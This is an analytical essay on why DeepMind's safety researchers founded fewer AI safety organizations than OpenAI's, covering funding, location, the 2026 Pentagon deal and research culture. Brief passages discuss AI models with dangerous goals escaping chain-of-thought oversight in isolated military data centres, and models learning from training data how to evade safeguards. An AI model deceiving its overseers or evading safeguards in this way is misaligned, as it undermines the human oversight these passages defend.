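Living in London probably made it harder for DeepMind's safety staff to get to know the people who paid for AI safety work. But it can't have been decisive, because other people founded a safety start-up there in 2022, and DeepMind researchers from outside safety later raised very large sums there. Funding changed more than geography did, since by 2026 Coefficient Giving had far more money to give and was looking for founders.

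### The case for location

OpenAI's early safety staff lived among venture investors, other founders and donors who worried about AI. The best evidence comes from a 2017 grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). According to the funder's *OpenAI general support* (2017), both organizations were in San Francisco, which the funder expected to help them communicate. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and planned to visit about once a week. OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

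When Christiano and both Amodeis founded organizations in 2021, they had known the head of a major safety funder for at least four years. There is no sign that anybody on DeepMind's safety staff had connections this close. A researcher in London could send the same funder a proposal, but a funder has little evidence for judging a nonprofit that doesn't exist yet, so already knowing the founder helps a great deal.

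The ties between funders and founders in the Bay Area have lasted. METR's *Ajeya Cotra* states that Cotra led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and now works at METR, Beth Barnes's organization. Coefficient Giving also takes on trainees in the Bay Area through the research programme MATS. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* lists support for new organizations as part of the trainees' work.

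Adam Gleave's career roughly fits the location argument. According to his Foresight Institute profile, he spent time at DeepMind working with Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving. He also earned a doctorate at Berkeley on an Open Philanthropy fellowship and co-founded FAR AI, a nonprofit that develops new lines of alignment research. FAR AI does not count toward DeepMind's total, because Gleave came to it from Berkeley, not from DeepMind's safety staff. But he had learned from DeepMind's researchers and then had years to meet people in California.

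Open Philanthropy grew closer to OpenAI partly for reasons other than distance. In 2017 it wanted to work closely with a leading AI developer, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the best fits. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that had asked for money for safety research and could offer a board seat, while DeepMind belonged to Google and had no obvious need for a donor. Open Philanthropy was also already funding Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an early partner of DeepMind's in safety research, so it knew at least some of the people around DeepMind. By 2024 DeepMind's safety organization was led by Anca Dragan, who also has a post in the Bay Area as a professor at Berkeley.

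### DeepMind founders outside safety

Researchers in other parts of DeepMind founded quite a lot of companies in London, which suggests that London itself did not hold people back. Tech.eu's *DeepMind alumni start dozens of European startups in last 18 months* (2026) reported that Evertrace, a firm that tracks new founders for investors, had found 112 former DeepMind staff who had started a company or seemed about to. Of these, 70 were in the United States and 28 in the UK.

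Only 38 of the 112 had definitely started a company. The other 74 described themselves as working in "stealth", which often means that someone is preparing a start-up but can mean other things. The list also uses a broad definition of DeepMind alumni, which includes former interns and someone who had received a DeepMind scholarship. *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni* (Chandler, 2026) gives the same total for a period of about a year rather than 18 months.

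The American lead supports the location argument only if DeepMind's staff in the United States founded companies at a higher rate than its staff in Britain. Their rate would be 2.5 times as high if DeepMind had equal numbers of staff in the two countries, but the same if it had 2.5 times as many in the United States. Google DeepMind has had many more people in California since it absorbed Google Brain, and some founders may have moved there from London to start their companies.

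The largest of the British companies is David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI that learns by trial and error rather than from human writing. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* reports that two American venture firms, Sequoia and Lightspeed, led its $1.1 billion first round. Exame's *Como um cientista levantou US$ 1,1 bilhão* (2026) adds that the British Business Bank and Sovereign AI, a new state fund, took part.

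Silver did not have to go to California to find investors. Heather Gorham, then a partner at the venture firm Flying Fish, approached him in early 2024, long before he left DeepMind, in case he ever decided to start a company. Her firm made the first investment, and she later joined him (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Few researchers are famous enough for an investor to court them for two years, so Silver's case is weak evidence of what a junior member of the safety team could have raised.

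He was not alone, however. Chandler describes Recursive Superintelligence, co-founded by the former DeepMind scientist Tim Rocktäschel, as a London company and says it raised $500 million. In October 2026 Thore Graepel, who co-created DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, announced Metis Reasoning. *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Metis will have its office in King's Cross, the part of London where DeepMind is also based, and is said to be raising a large round.

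Metis's work is close to safety work because it aims to stop AI systems from inventing facts or doing more than their users asked. One of its founders told Constantin (2026, *Metis Reasoning*) that the arguments today's models produce "basically can't be trusted". Metis is not counted here because Graepel did not come from DeepMind's safety staff, but its example suggests that investors in London will listen to a pitch about reliability.

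Other former DeepMind researchers chose the United States. Reflection AI has its headquarters in New York, and Noah Goodman co-founded Humans&, an American company that raised $480 million in its first round. But a DeepMind researcher could raise a lot of money without leaving London, at least by 2026.

It is less clear how long this has been true. Sifted, which covers European start-ups, found in an older count from LinkedIn profiles that 16 former DeepMind staff had launched ventures in twelve months, up from seven the year before. The rise from 16 to 112 is partly due to Sifted and Evertrace using different methods. Still, people from all over DeepMind seem to have been founding more companies, with the safety staff part of that trend. Investors' growing interest in AI could explain the trend without any change in the safety team itself.

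The companies outside safety also aren't evidence of whether a safety nonprofit could have found funding in London, because venture investors expect a profit, which neither Resolution nor Sampura offers. Mantic is a better test, because Toby Shevlane came from DeepMind's safety staff and had something to sell. Episode 1, a London venture firm, led Mantic's first round, according to Tech.eu. A former safety researcher could therefore raise money locally for a product, but needed a donor to work on proving theorems.

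### Safety organizations that other people founded in London

In April 2022, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture, a London start-up for alignment research. Nobody from DeepMind's safety staff had founded an organization by then. Most of Conjecture's founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, an online group of volunteers that built open language models. Its investors included the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, the future Safe Superintelligence co-founder Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe.

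Conjecture is evidence against the location argument. Its founders were in London and had less impressive careers than those of senior DeepMind researchers, but they persuaded well-known American investors to pay for alignment research. A DeepMind safety researcher would probably have had a good chance of doing the same in early 2022. That opportunity may have been brief, because Bankman-Fried's business collapsed that November, ending one of the biggest sources of money for AI safety.

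Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, started in London the following year, again without founders from DeepMind. It later got money from California too. In a May 2026 reply to Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a reader named Apollo and METR among five organizations that could each use another $10 million. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded nearly all of them.

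London has also gained some local support. In 2024, Matt Clifford ran a programme for founders who wanted to make a future with powerful AI go well. He ran it at Entrepreneurs First, a London company that helps people find co-founders and raise money, and whose backers include DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. UK AISI's alignment team, where Irving worked, ran a £30 million fund for alignment research.

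Conjecture and Apollo therefore show that London could support a safety organization after 2021, but they aren't evidence about earlier years, when fewer people wanted to fund AI safety anywhere. Distance may have mattered more then, because founders depended on a few donors who mostly knew one another.

### Early money for Anthropic and ARC

Anthropic's safety-minded founders raised large sums well before 2026. In May 2021, a few months after they left OpenAI, Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million in funding for research that needed a lot of computing power. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor. Other investors included former Google head Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose foundation provides most of Coefficient Giving's money.

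Many of these people were interested in AI risk for reasons beyond profit, but not all of them lived near Anthropic. Tallinn is Estonian and had been an early investor in DeepMind. Bankman-Fried, who led Anthropic's next round, was running his company from the Bahamas. Access to funding probably depended on belonging to a network of people who took AI risk seriously. Living in San Francisco helped people join that network, but someone at DeepMind could also have reached Tallinn.

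Christiano needed much less money for ARC because theoretical research requires little beyond salaries. He could start small, without raising $100 million. His years as an adviser to Open Philanthropy would also have made him unusually easy for donors to trust. A DeepMind theorist could have started something equally cheap, so a shortage of money alone is unlikely to explain why London had no similar nonprofit.

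| Organization | Main location | Early money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco | $124 million (2021) | Tallinn, Moskovitz, Schmidt and others |
| Goodfire | San Francisco | $7 million (2024) | Venture investors |
| Mantic | London | $4 million (2025) | Episode 1 and others |
| Sampura Research | London | $6.5 million, plus $4.2 million pledged (2026) | Includes Coefficient Giving |
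| Resolution | Berkeley | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions (2026) | Coefficient Giving |

### What changed in 2026

Coefficient Giving now gives away far more money than it used to. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and training people for the field. It was on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

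Resolution received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever. The founders had planned to raise $100–150 million at first. Resolution says only six weeks passed between their first conversation with Coefficient Giving and confirmation of the grant. Of the total, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. Even without it, Resolution has nearly as much as Anthropic raised in its first round. Irving had already decided to start a nonprofit, so the grant may have affected Resolution's size more than whether it existed.

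Distance did not prevent Rishub Jain, a researcher from London, from working out a plan for Sampura with a funder in San Francisco. Jain had asked for a small grant, and the funder encouraged him to plan something bigger. That encouragement mattered more than distance to whether Sampura existed. NDTV Profit reports that the resulting funding covers 18 months of work.

Both founders had years of experience at leading laboratories, and a Coefficient Giving programme officer told NDTV Profit that it was important to fund experienced scientists outside the companies. But Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024 to bring more people into AI safety, also received generous funding. It got $50 million for two years and plans to use some of it to help start other organizations. Coefficient Giving seems to have become more ambitious in general, and senior researchers benefited because they could propose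 large projects.

Coefficient Giving had also begun to look for founders rather than wait for them to apply. In December 2025, it wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it and other funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted to support. According to Coefficient Giving, by May 2026 its staff were choosing gaps in the field, finding a suitable founder for each and helping that person get started. Its later call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, offers a reward to anyone who refers a successful founder, and Coefficient Giving says it particularly hopes to find founders among staff at the leading AI companies.

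These posts are partly advertisements, so they may overstate how badly the field needs more people. But Resolution also says that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams makes it harder to spend the available money. If both are right, Coefficient Giving would have welcomed a good proposal from DeepMind before 2026, and the main thing missing was someone to make one.

Active recruitment could still have reduced the disadvantage of living in London. When a funder waits for proposals, it helps to have a friend who can explain what the funder wants and encourage a bigger plan. Amodei and Christiano had that kind of access in 2017, and Jain got something similar from a programme officer in 2026. This explanation is an inference, and Sampura is the only clear example from DeepMind so far. If the explanation is right, more founders should come from London as Coefficient Giving searches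 more actively for them.

Philanthropy cannot explain all the founding after 2023, because Goodfire and Mantic raised venture capital. Coefficient Giving did not favour people from DeepMind either, since it also supported AVERI, whose founder came from OpenAI. More money and a more active funder help explain why DeepMind's count rose in 2026, but they explain the original gap between the two laboratories less well.

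Geography played only a small part in Irving's history. In *Reflections on AISI* he wrote that he was moving back to the Bay Area for family reasons, but it is unclear whether Resolution would have chosen Berkeley otherwise. When he left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the British government, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, which had the newest models and the most computing power. A larger grant would therefore probably not have persuaded him to found a research nonprofit that year, wherever he lived. He now calls that view "a bad take" and thinks independent researchers can do much more than he had realized.

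## Was there less conflict over mission at DeepMind, or did it end differently?

DeepMind had a lot of conflict over its mission, but the conflict ended differently than at OpenAI. At OpenAI, senior people fell out with one another, and those who lost left, sometimes together. DeepMind's longest dispute was with its owner, Google, and DeepMind's leaders stayed after losing it. When DeepMind's staff objected to military contracts in 2026, they signed petitions, tried to unionize and resigned one at a time.

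### How disagreements lead to new organizations

Disagreement is a common cause of spin-offs in other industries. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) collects the histories of leading spin-offs in cars, semiconductors and lasers. Many began when senior people lost an argument about what their company should do. Ransom Olds, for example, gave up control of his car company in return for money from the businessman Samuel Smith. He then clashed with Smith over whether to make larger cars and how to reduce defects. He lost his job in 1904 and founded a new company with help from some of his old investors. Two years later, his former sales manager and chief engineer also left the original company, because Smith's side had dropped a car they wanted to make.

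Klepper and Thompson turned this pattern into a model. A company does best when its strategy, x, is close to an ideal strategy, θ, which nobody knows for certain:

value of the company = A − (θ − x)²

Here A is the most the company could be worth. Each manager has an estimate of θ, and the company follows a weighted average of those estimates. Suppose one manager's estimate differs from the one her colleagues share by d, and her own estimate has weight w in the decision. The company's strategy then misses what she thinks is ideal by (1 − w) × d. She leaves to found her own company when the loss she sees is at least as large as the cost of founding one, k:

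(1 − w)² × d² ≥ k

If d is 4 and k is 9, a manager with half the influence (w = 0.5) sees a loss of 4, which is less than k, so she stays. If her influence falls to a tenth (w = 0.1), the loss rises to about 13, which is more than k, so she leaves even though nobody's opinion has changed.

This could also explain why companies in the research produce more spin-offs around the time they are bought or get a new chief executive. The founders were often top managers or leading scientists, who had strong views about strategy and a chance of finding investors.

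Klepper and Thompson's case studies are limited as evidence about DeepMind because they chose successful spin-offs and looked for the causes, which cannot show how often a serious disagreement produces no spin-off. Their model also leaves out some of an unhappy manager's options. In the model she can only stay or found an organization, but in practice she can also join a competitor, or stay and complain.

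The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* calls leaving an organization "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Founding a competitor is an unusual kind of exit because the people who leave can carry out the plan they had been arguing for.

### OpenAI's ruptures

Anthropic's founders fit this research well, since several held senior jobs at OpenAI and reportedly left over disagreements about AI safety. Dario Amodei has said he preferred to build his own vision rather than argue with someone else's. People who disagree about how to develop the most powerful AI models can only test their alternative by developing such models themselves. That requires a new laboratory and many colleagues, which gives them a good reason to leave together.

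The next conflict at OpenAI came in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, a board member, took part. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back, and within days it did. According to Goldman, the board then lost three members who had focused on AGI safety.

The board had the formal power to remove Altman, but the staff had more power in practice because they could plausibly all leave at once. The result discouraged people who worried about safety. Daniel Kokotajlo already had doubts about OpenAI's culture, but he told Goldman that the crisis "sort of sealed the deal". He thought that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, gathered more power afterwards while people focused on AGI safety lost influence, though he admitted that he had not seen what happened behind the scenes. In Klepper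 and Thompson's terms, w had fallen for the safety staff.

Superalignment ended in May 2024, when its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo suspected that many who left that year shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what could be published.

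OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate about risk. It had also set up a new safety and security committee that May. Kokotajlo himself said that some of the researchers who remained when Superalignment ended had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

Some of that research moved to Anthropic with the people who left. *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* (Thompson and Chen, 2011) points out that people often start spin-offs to continue work their employer is giving up, although economists usually assume that spin-offs exist to pursue new ideas. These researchers fit that pattern, except that they could join an existing spin-off instead of starting one.

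People who followed these departures disagree about how many were protests. One estimated that around six people criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Another thought that only one or two people had ever quit a leading laboratory mainly to protest its safety policies, and that most of those who left expected to do more good elsewhere.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a safety policy. One former OpenAI employee said that distrust of its leaders was a significant reason for leaving, but that its safety policies were not. This person wanted better security but thought it was hard to know which policies an AI company should adopt. If bad policies had been the reason, the employee would first have checked what OpenAI was already doing and raised specific objections internally.

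Someone who dislikes a company's policy can stay and argue for a better one, if they trust the leaders to consider it honestly. Once they lose that trust, a better policy doesn't help much, because the same leaders will decide whether to follow it. Distrust therefore gives people a stronger reason to leave than disagreement over any particular policy. It also gives them a reason to found a new organization, if they want to choose who runs it.

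### DeepMind's long dispute with Google

DeepMind's founders worried about control from the start. They sold the company to Google in 2014, and Demis Hassabis later said the understanding was that its technology would not be used for military or intelligence purposes. An independent ethics board was reportedly another condition of the sale. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reproduces a short history of what followed by Andreas Kirsch, the researcher who later resigned over Google's military work. According to Kirsch, the board held one informal meeting in 2015 and then effectively disappeared.

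DeepMind's leaders then sought more independence for the whole laboratory. They proposed several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure normally used by nonprofits, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

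If those talks had succeeded, DeepMind would have left Google a few months after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, taking its staff, models and safety team with it. It might have become the largest safety-minded spin-off. The dispute was about who should control very powerful AI, so it's hard to argue that people at DeepMind had no serious disagreement about mission before 2025.

But DeepMind's most senior people sided with the staff who wanted more protection from Google. A safety researcher who agreed with Hassabis had a good reason to stay and hope that he won, whereas a researcher at OpenAI who agreed with Amodei in 2020 had a good reason to leave with him. There is no sign that any of DeepMind's safety staff left because the talks failed, and they may not have felt betrayed, since Hassabis had tried to get what they wanted.

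Fairchild Semiconductor, one of Klepper and Thompson's main cases, was a Silicon Valley chipmaker with an owner on the other side of the United States. Tension with that owner helped drive out many of its senior people, including Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, who left in 1968 to found Intel. Fairchild produced 24 spin-offs in all. DeepMind also had a distant owner, and Hassabis and Shane Legg, another of its co-founders, could have left for the same reason, but they stayed.

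Hassabis instead changed his mind about how to keep AI safe. He had wanted safeguards that would work even if DeepMind and Google did not trust each other. After losing that argument, he decided to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would have a say when safety questions came up. He has said that "Safety isn't about governance structures," and he thought a governance board would probably fail in a crisis anyway. Critics such as Kirsch reply that trust doesn't help when the trusted person loses an argument, and they cite what Google did next.

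In February 2025 Google removed a section from its AI principles that had ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It had adopted those limits in 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a military contract. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. He argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would win out, and later said that the company's principles had not changed. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many engineers were angry, and that their anger eventually led to a campaign for a union.

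### Alex Turner and the Pentagon deal

The dispute became much more serious in early 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Alex Turner, the DeepMind safety researcher who resigned that June, thought Google would agree to the Pentagon's terms unless somebody imposed consequences for doing so.

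*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes in unusual detail how employees voiced concerns inside the company. In February, Turner posted on an internal discussion channel, urging Google to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 people responded with a heart, and he privately contacted people who had. With help from friends, he then gathered about 250 signatures within a day or two on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

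Turner also encouraged Dean and others to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Eighteen people from DeepMind signed, eight of them because of Turner. The New York Times later reported that the signatures added to some Pentagon officials' worries that Google might back out of a deal. The protest probably had some effect, though it did not stop the deal.

Turner next proposed contract terms and a review body in a 25-page document. The body would advise Google on contracts, and Google would have to tell all its AI staff if it overruled that advice. He hoped Dean would lead it, but Dean did not take up the idea over lunch in March. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but expected a reply to take months.

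Google signed the deal in late April. About 600 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not to allow such work. Turner says he signed it before the news broke, while Nolan dates the letter after the deal. The contract included language on how the military should not use the models, but Turner says it was not binding. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements. Google had also stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, and Turner accepts this as evidence that its internal checks sometimes work.

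Turner left on 9 June, according to the author's note in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, which he published in July. He had already begun to think in February that he might do better safety work elsewhere, but he believes he would have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed the deal. He had no other job lined up and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

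At that point he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, who was a director of security for Google's Android phone software and did not work at DeepMind. TechRadar's *Google management has lost its moral compass* describes Mayrhofer's resignation letter. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that by August multiple employees had publicly tied their resignations to the Pentagon deal. Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October, but people were still leaving separately.

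Those who stayed also had a new way to protest. In May, a group of DeepMind's London staff began the first formal attempt to unionize a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides soon disagreed about which employees the union should represent, though Google said it was negotiating in good faith. A union lets employees object to a contract without leaving, and because it needs members who still work there, it gives them a reason to stay rather than found a new organization.

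### The changes of August and September 2026

On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in California, took over daily operations and now reports directly to Pichai. Shortly afterwards, Dean and several other senior researchers announced that they were leaving, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026). Engineers told Fortune that DeepMind was losing some of its independence and that power was moving from London to California.

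Google disputed this. A spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, that Hassabis and many other leaders would remain in London, and that his new role expanded his responsibilities. Nolan's sources also blamed the tension on late models, long hours and rivals' pay offers, so a dispute over mission does not explain the whole upheaval.

A few weeks later, DeepMind's responsibility team moved to Google's global affairs organization. DIGITIMES reported worries about the team's independence that closely resemble the earlier arguments about ethics boards.

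If Klepper and Thompson's pattern holds, such changes should produce more spin-offs, because they reduce the influence of people who had relied on Hassabis. Dean's departure may be an early example, although he was not on the safety staff. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he suggested he would have more freedom outside a public company to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

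### Military contracts and AGI risk

One plausible reason the Pentagon deal produced no new organization is that the dispute was about a contract rather than how to build AGI. Someone who thinks a company is building AGI the wrong way may need a laboratory to try the right way, but nobody needs a new laboratory to refuse a contract, and Anthropic had already refused the same terms. The usual remedies for such a dispute are better contracts, a union or a new law, and Turner now recommends binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

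OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is a rough comparison, because it raised the same issue at a company that had produced many founders. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics there, resigned in March 2026. Futurism's *Open Season* quotes her calling it "a governance concern first and foremost", because OpenAI had rushed the announcement before defining the limits. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public (2026). More than 1,000 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google signed a joint letter against such uses.

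Military contracts led to much the same response at both companies, a widely signed letter and individual resignations. This is decent evidence that disputes over military contracts are less likely than disputes over AGI to lead people to found new organizations. These events are very recent, though, and a new organization could still come from either company.

Military use and AGI risk also overlap. For Turner, the dispute over the Pentagon deal was partly about existential risk. One of the best ways to catch an AI system deceiving people is to read its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Turner expects the military to run Google's models in isolated data centres, where Google's staff cannot see this text and nobody else is trained to check it. If a model there had dangerous goals, he argues, it would have weak oversight and access to powerful people.

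The subject of the conflict also cannot explain what happened before 2025, because the talks about autonomy concerned AGI directly and did not lead any safety staff to found organizations either.

### Why nobody left as a group

Turner considered organizing a group but decided against it. He thought Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary engineers quit, because the company depended on a few people who were hard to replace. He also thought a group of senior people would be easy to break up, because Pichai could offer some of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, and the rest would lose confidence in one another. Turner therefore built his plan around one person, Dean, with a few senior colleagues ready to support him.

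If ten people each have an 80% chance of carrying out a threat to resign, and decide independently, the chance that all ten resign is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With five people it is about 33%. In reality the decisions are linked, because each person watches what the others do, so one person backing out can lead several more to do the same.

People who leave to found a company have less of this problem. Their plan does not depend on changing their employer's mind, and it may still work if two of them accept a bonus and stay. Each person who leaves also gets a job, colleagues and probably shares in the new company. Someone who resigns in protest, as Turner did, gives up a salary and gets none of these. Anthropic's founders therefore had a reason to stay united that the opponents of the Pentagon deal did not.

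This does not explain why nobody on DeepMind's safety staff organized a founding group in earlier years. Klepper and Thompson's cases suggest that somebody very senior usually has to start such a group. The vice president of research did so at OpenAI, but the closest equivalents at DeepMind were its founders, who stayed.

### Trust in DeepMind's leaders

Safety staff had much more reason to trust Hassabis than to trust most chief executives. Rohin Shah of DeepMind's AGI safety team told Wiblin that concern about safety was one reason Hassabis founded the company. DeepMind had paid for an AGI safety team for years without having to. Hassabis and Legg, now chief AGI scientist, had both signed the 2018 weapons pledge, and both were still at DeepMind in 2026.

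Turner's account suggests that such trust did make people slower to act. When he warned senior managers that Google would sign an unrestricted deal, they told him not to worry, because the leaders cared about the same issues. He wrote a memo listing reasons to doubt this, including Google's weakened principles and the government pressure it faced, but he doesn't think he persuaded them. The managers believed the system would work, so they waited until it had failed and Google had signed. This is close to what Hirschman meant by loyalty.

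Very little evidence shows how widely DeepMind's safety staff trusted Hassabis or Legg, and none of it comes from a survey. A former employee told Nolan that Hassabis was "known but not seen", and an engineer had never seen him walk around the Gemini area. Google replied that he was often in the London office and regularly visited California. Trust is a reasonable explanation for the years up to 2021, when Hassabis was still fighting for independence. It is a weaker explanation after February 2025, when he signed the announcement that removed the limits on weapons.

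### More moderate views of risk

Safety researchers at DeepMind may also have been less alarmed than those at OpenAI. Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that AI systems could plausibly end up with dangerous goals, but that no argument had convinced him this would happen by default. He expected most problems to appear early enough for researchers to work on them. Someone with that view has less reason to conclude that a laboratory is about to do something seriously wrong. Kokotajlo, by contrast, thought OpenAI was close to AGI and unready for it when he left.

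Shah also thinks outsiders should treat AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. He said a model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed and skill in many languages, and a change made for safety can unexpectedly damage several others. He thinks companies do care about safety but can make only a few such changes at a time, so the best approach is to show them exactly what to do and why it will not break anything else. He called company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems safe on a technical level. His argument gives safety researchers a strong reason to stay at a company and push for change from inside.

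Shah and Turner disagree most sharply over promises. Turner thinks a principle is useful because it binds people before they are tempted to break it. Shah dislikes firm commitments because the best action changes as research advances. His example was an old idea to train models on more writing about alignment so that they could help with alignment research. Researchers now tend to prefer removing such writing from the training data, partly because a model might learn from it how to evade safeguards. A company that had promised to follow the old advice would now be doing harm.

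Shah's example is convincing for technical methods, but less so for a promise not to supply weapons, because new research will not usually show that such a promise was technically mistaken. He spoke before the Pentagon deal, so his remarks do not show what he thought of it.

They also don't show what his team thought. Shah was one leader, responsible for hiring and for getting work into Google's products, and people who disagreed with him may have been less likely to join or stay. Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, who left DeepMind's safety staff in 2026, both expressed far more worry in public than Shah did. Shah's views may also be a result of staying at DeepMind rather than a reason for it, because people who choose to remain at a company for years may come to see it more favourably.

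### The disagreements behind DeepMind's new organizations

DeepMind's safety staff did found organizations after disagreements, but the disagreements were mainly about research. Rishub Jain left the safety team after his colleagues lost confidence in a line of research he wanted to continue, and later founded Sampura. His case closely resembles that of Uniphase, one of the laser companies in Klepper and Thompson's study. A research manager left Spectra-Physics to make a smaller laser that the company had decided not to develop, and that laser became the basis for hand-held scanners.

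Geoffrey Irving, who co-founded Resolution, had a similar complaint about safety research at the big companies, though he came to this view only after leaving DeepMind. Neither his complaint nor Jain's depended on believing that DeepMind's leaders were dishonest. A research disagreement can be friendly, and it affects a few people at a time, which may be why the organizations founded by DeepMind's researchers appeared separately and stayed much smaller than Anthropic.

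Tom McGrath and Irving both left in late 2023, within a year of DeepMind's merger with Google Brain. This fits the finding that spin-offs become more common when control of a company changes, but neither man is known to have left because of the merger. The merger also put Hassabis in charge of a larger laboratory, so his allies had no obvious reason to leave. The changes of August 2026 will be a better test of the finding because they reduced his power.

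## Did DeepMind's research culture and jobs produce fewer founders?

DeepMind may have hired people less inclined to found organizations, or given its safety staff jobs that prepared them less well to do so. The evidence about the kind of people it hired is weak. The difference in jobs explains the founding of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence fairly well, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's former staff started founding small nonprofits years before DeepMind's did.

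### Do people who want to publish avoid founding organizations?

DeepMind built its reputation on published breakthroughs such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold. A former engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab. If the lab mainly attracted people who wanted to publish papers and work with good colleagues, few would have wanted to run a company. They would also have had little reason to leave while DeepMind let them publish.

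Many scientists will accept lower pay to be able to publish. Among postdoctoral biologists with several job offers, the jobs that let them do more science paid less. This pattern appears only when economists compare offers made to the same person, probably because the best scientists get offers with both higher pay and more science.

Scientists differ a lot in how much they care about publishing, though. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to work at firms that differed only in how much publishing they allowed. For example, someone who would accept $100,000 with publishing and $115,000 without it values publishing at $15,000 a year. Some respondents saw publishing as a burden. More able scientists tended to care more about publishing, so they asked for more money to give it up. DeepMind was selective, so it probably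 hired more than its share of people who wanted to publish.

But people who love research may still want to found an organization. Roach and Sauermann (2013), in *Founder or Joiner?*, surveyed 4,282 science and engineering doctoral students at 39 American universities. They found that 11% expected to start a company. Another 45% were "joiners", who liked the idea of working at a start-up but did not expect to found one. Students with a strong interest in basic research were more likely to be in one of these two groups than to prefer an established firm. Roach and Sauermann suggest that these students expected a start-up to give them more freedom to do basic research.

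This counts against the idea that DeepMind's researchers were too academic to become founders, but doesn't rule it out. The comparison was with established firms, and early DeepMind was much more like a university department with a company's computers. A researcher who would leave an ordinary company for a start-up might have been quite happy at DeepMind.

The survey also found differences between would-be founders and joiners. Students whose preference for autonomy was one standard deviation stronger were 68% more likely to be would-be founders rather than to prefer an established firm, but only 26% more likely to be joiners. Would-be founders were also more interested in management and in turning research into products. Students whose adviser had recently founded a company were more likely to want to found one themselves. Those in departments that encouraged start-up careers were more likely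 to want to join a start-up, but not to found one. A stronger desire for money did not distinguish either group from students who preferred established firms.

Autonomy is probably the most useful of these for understanding safety nonprofits, since many of them don't sell anything. Paul Christiano founded ARC to pursue his own theoretical research, and Geoffrey Irving wanted research that he thought the big companies neglected. For people like them, founding an organization can be a way to do more science.

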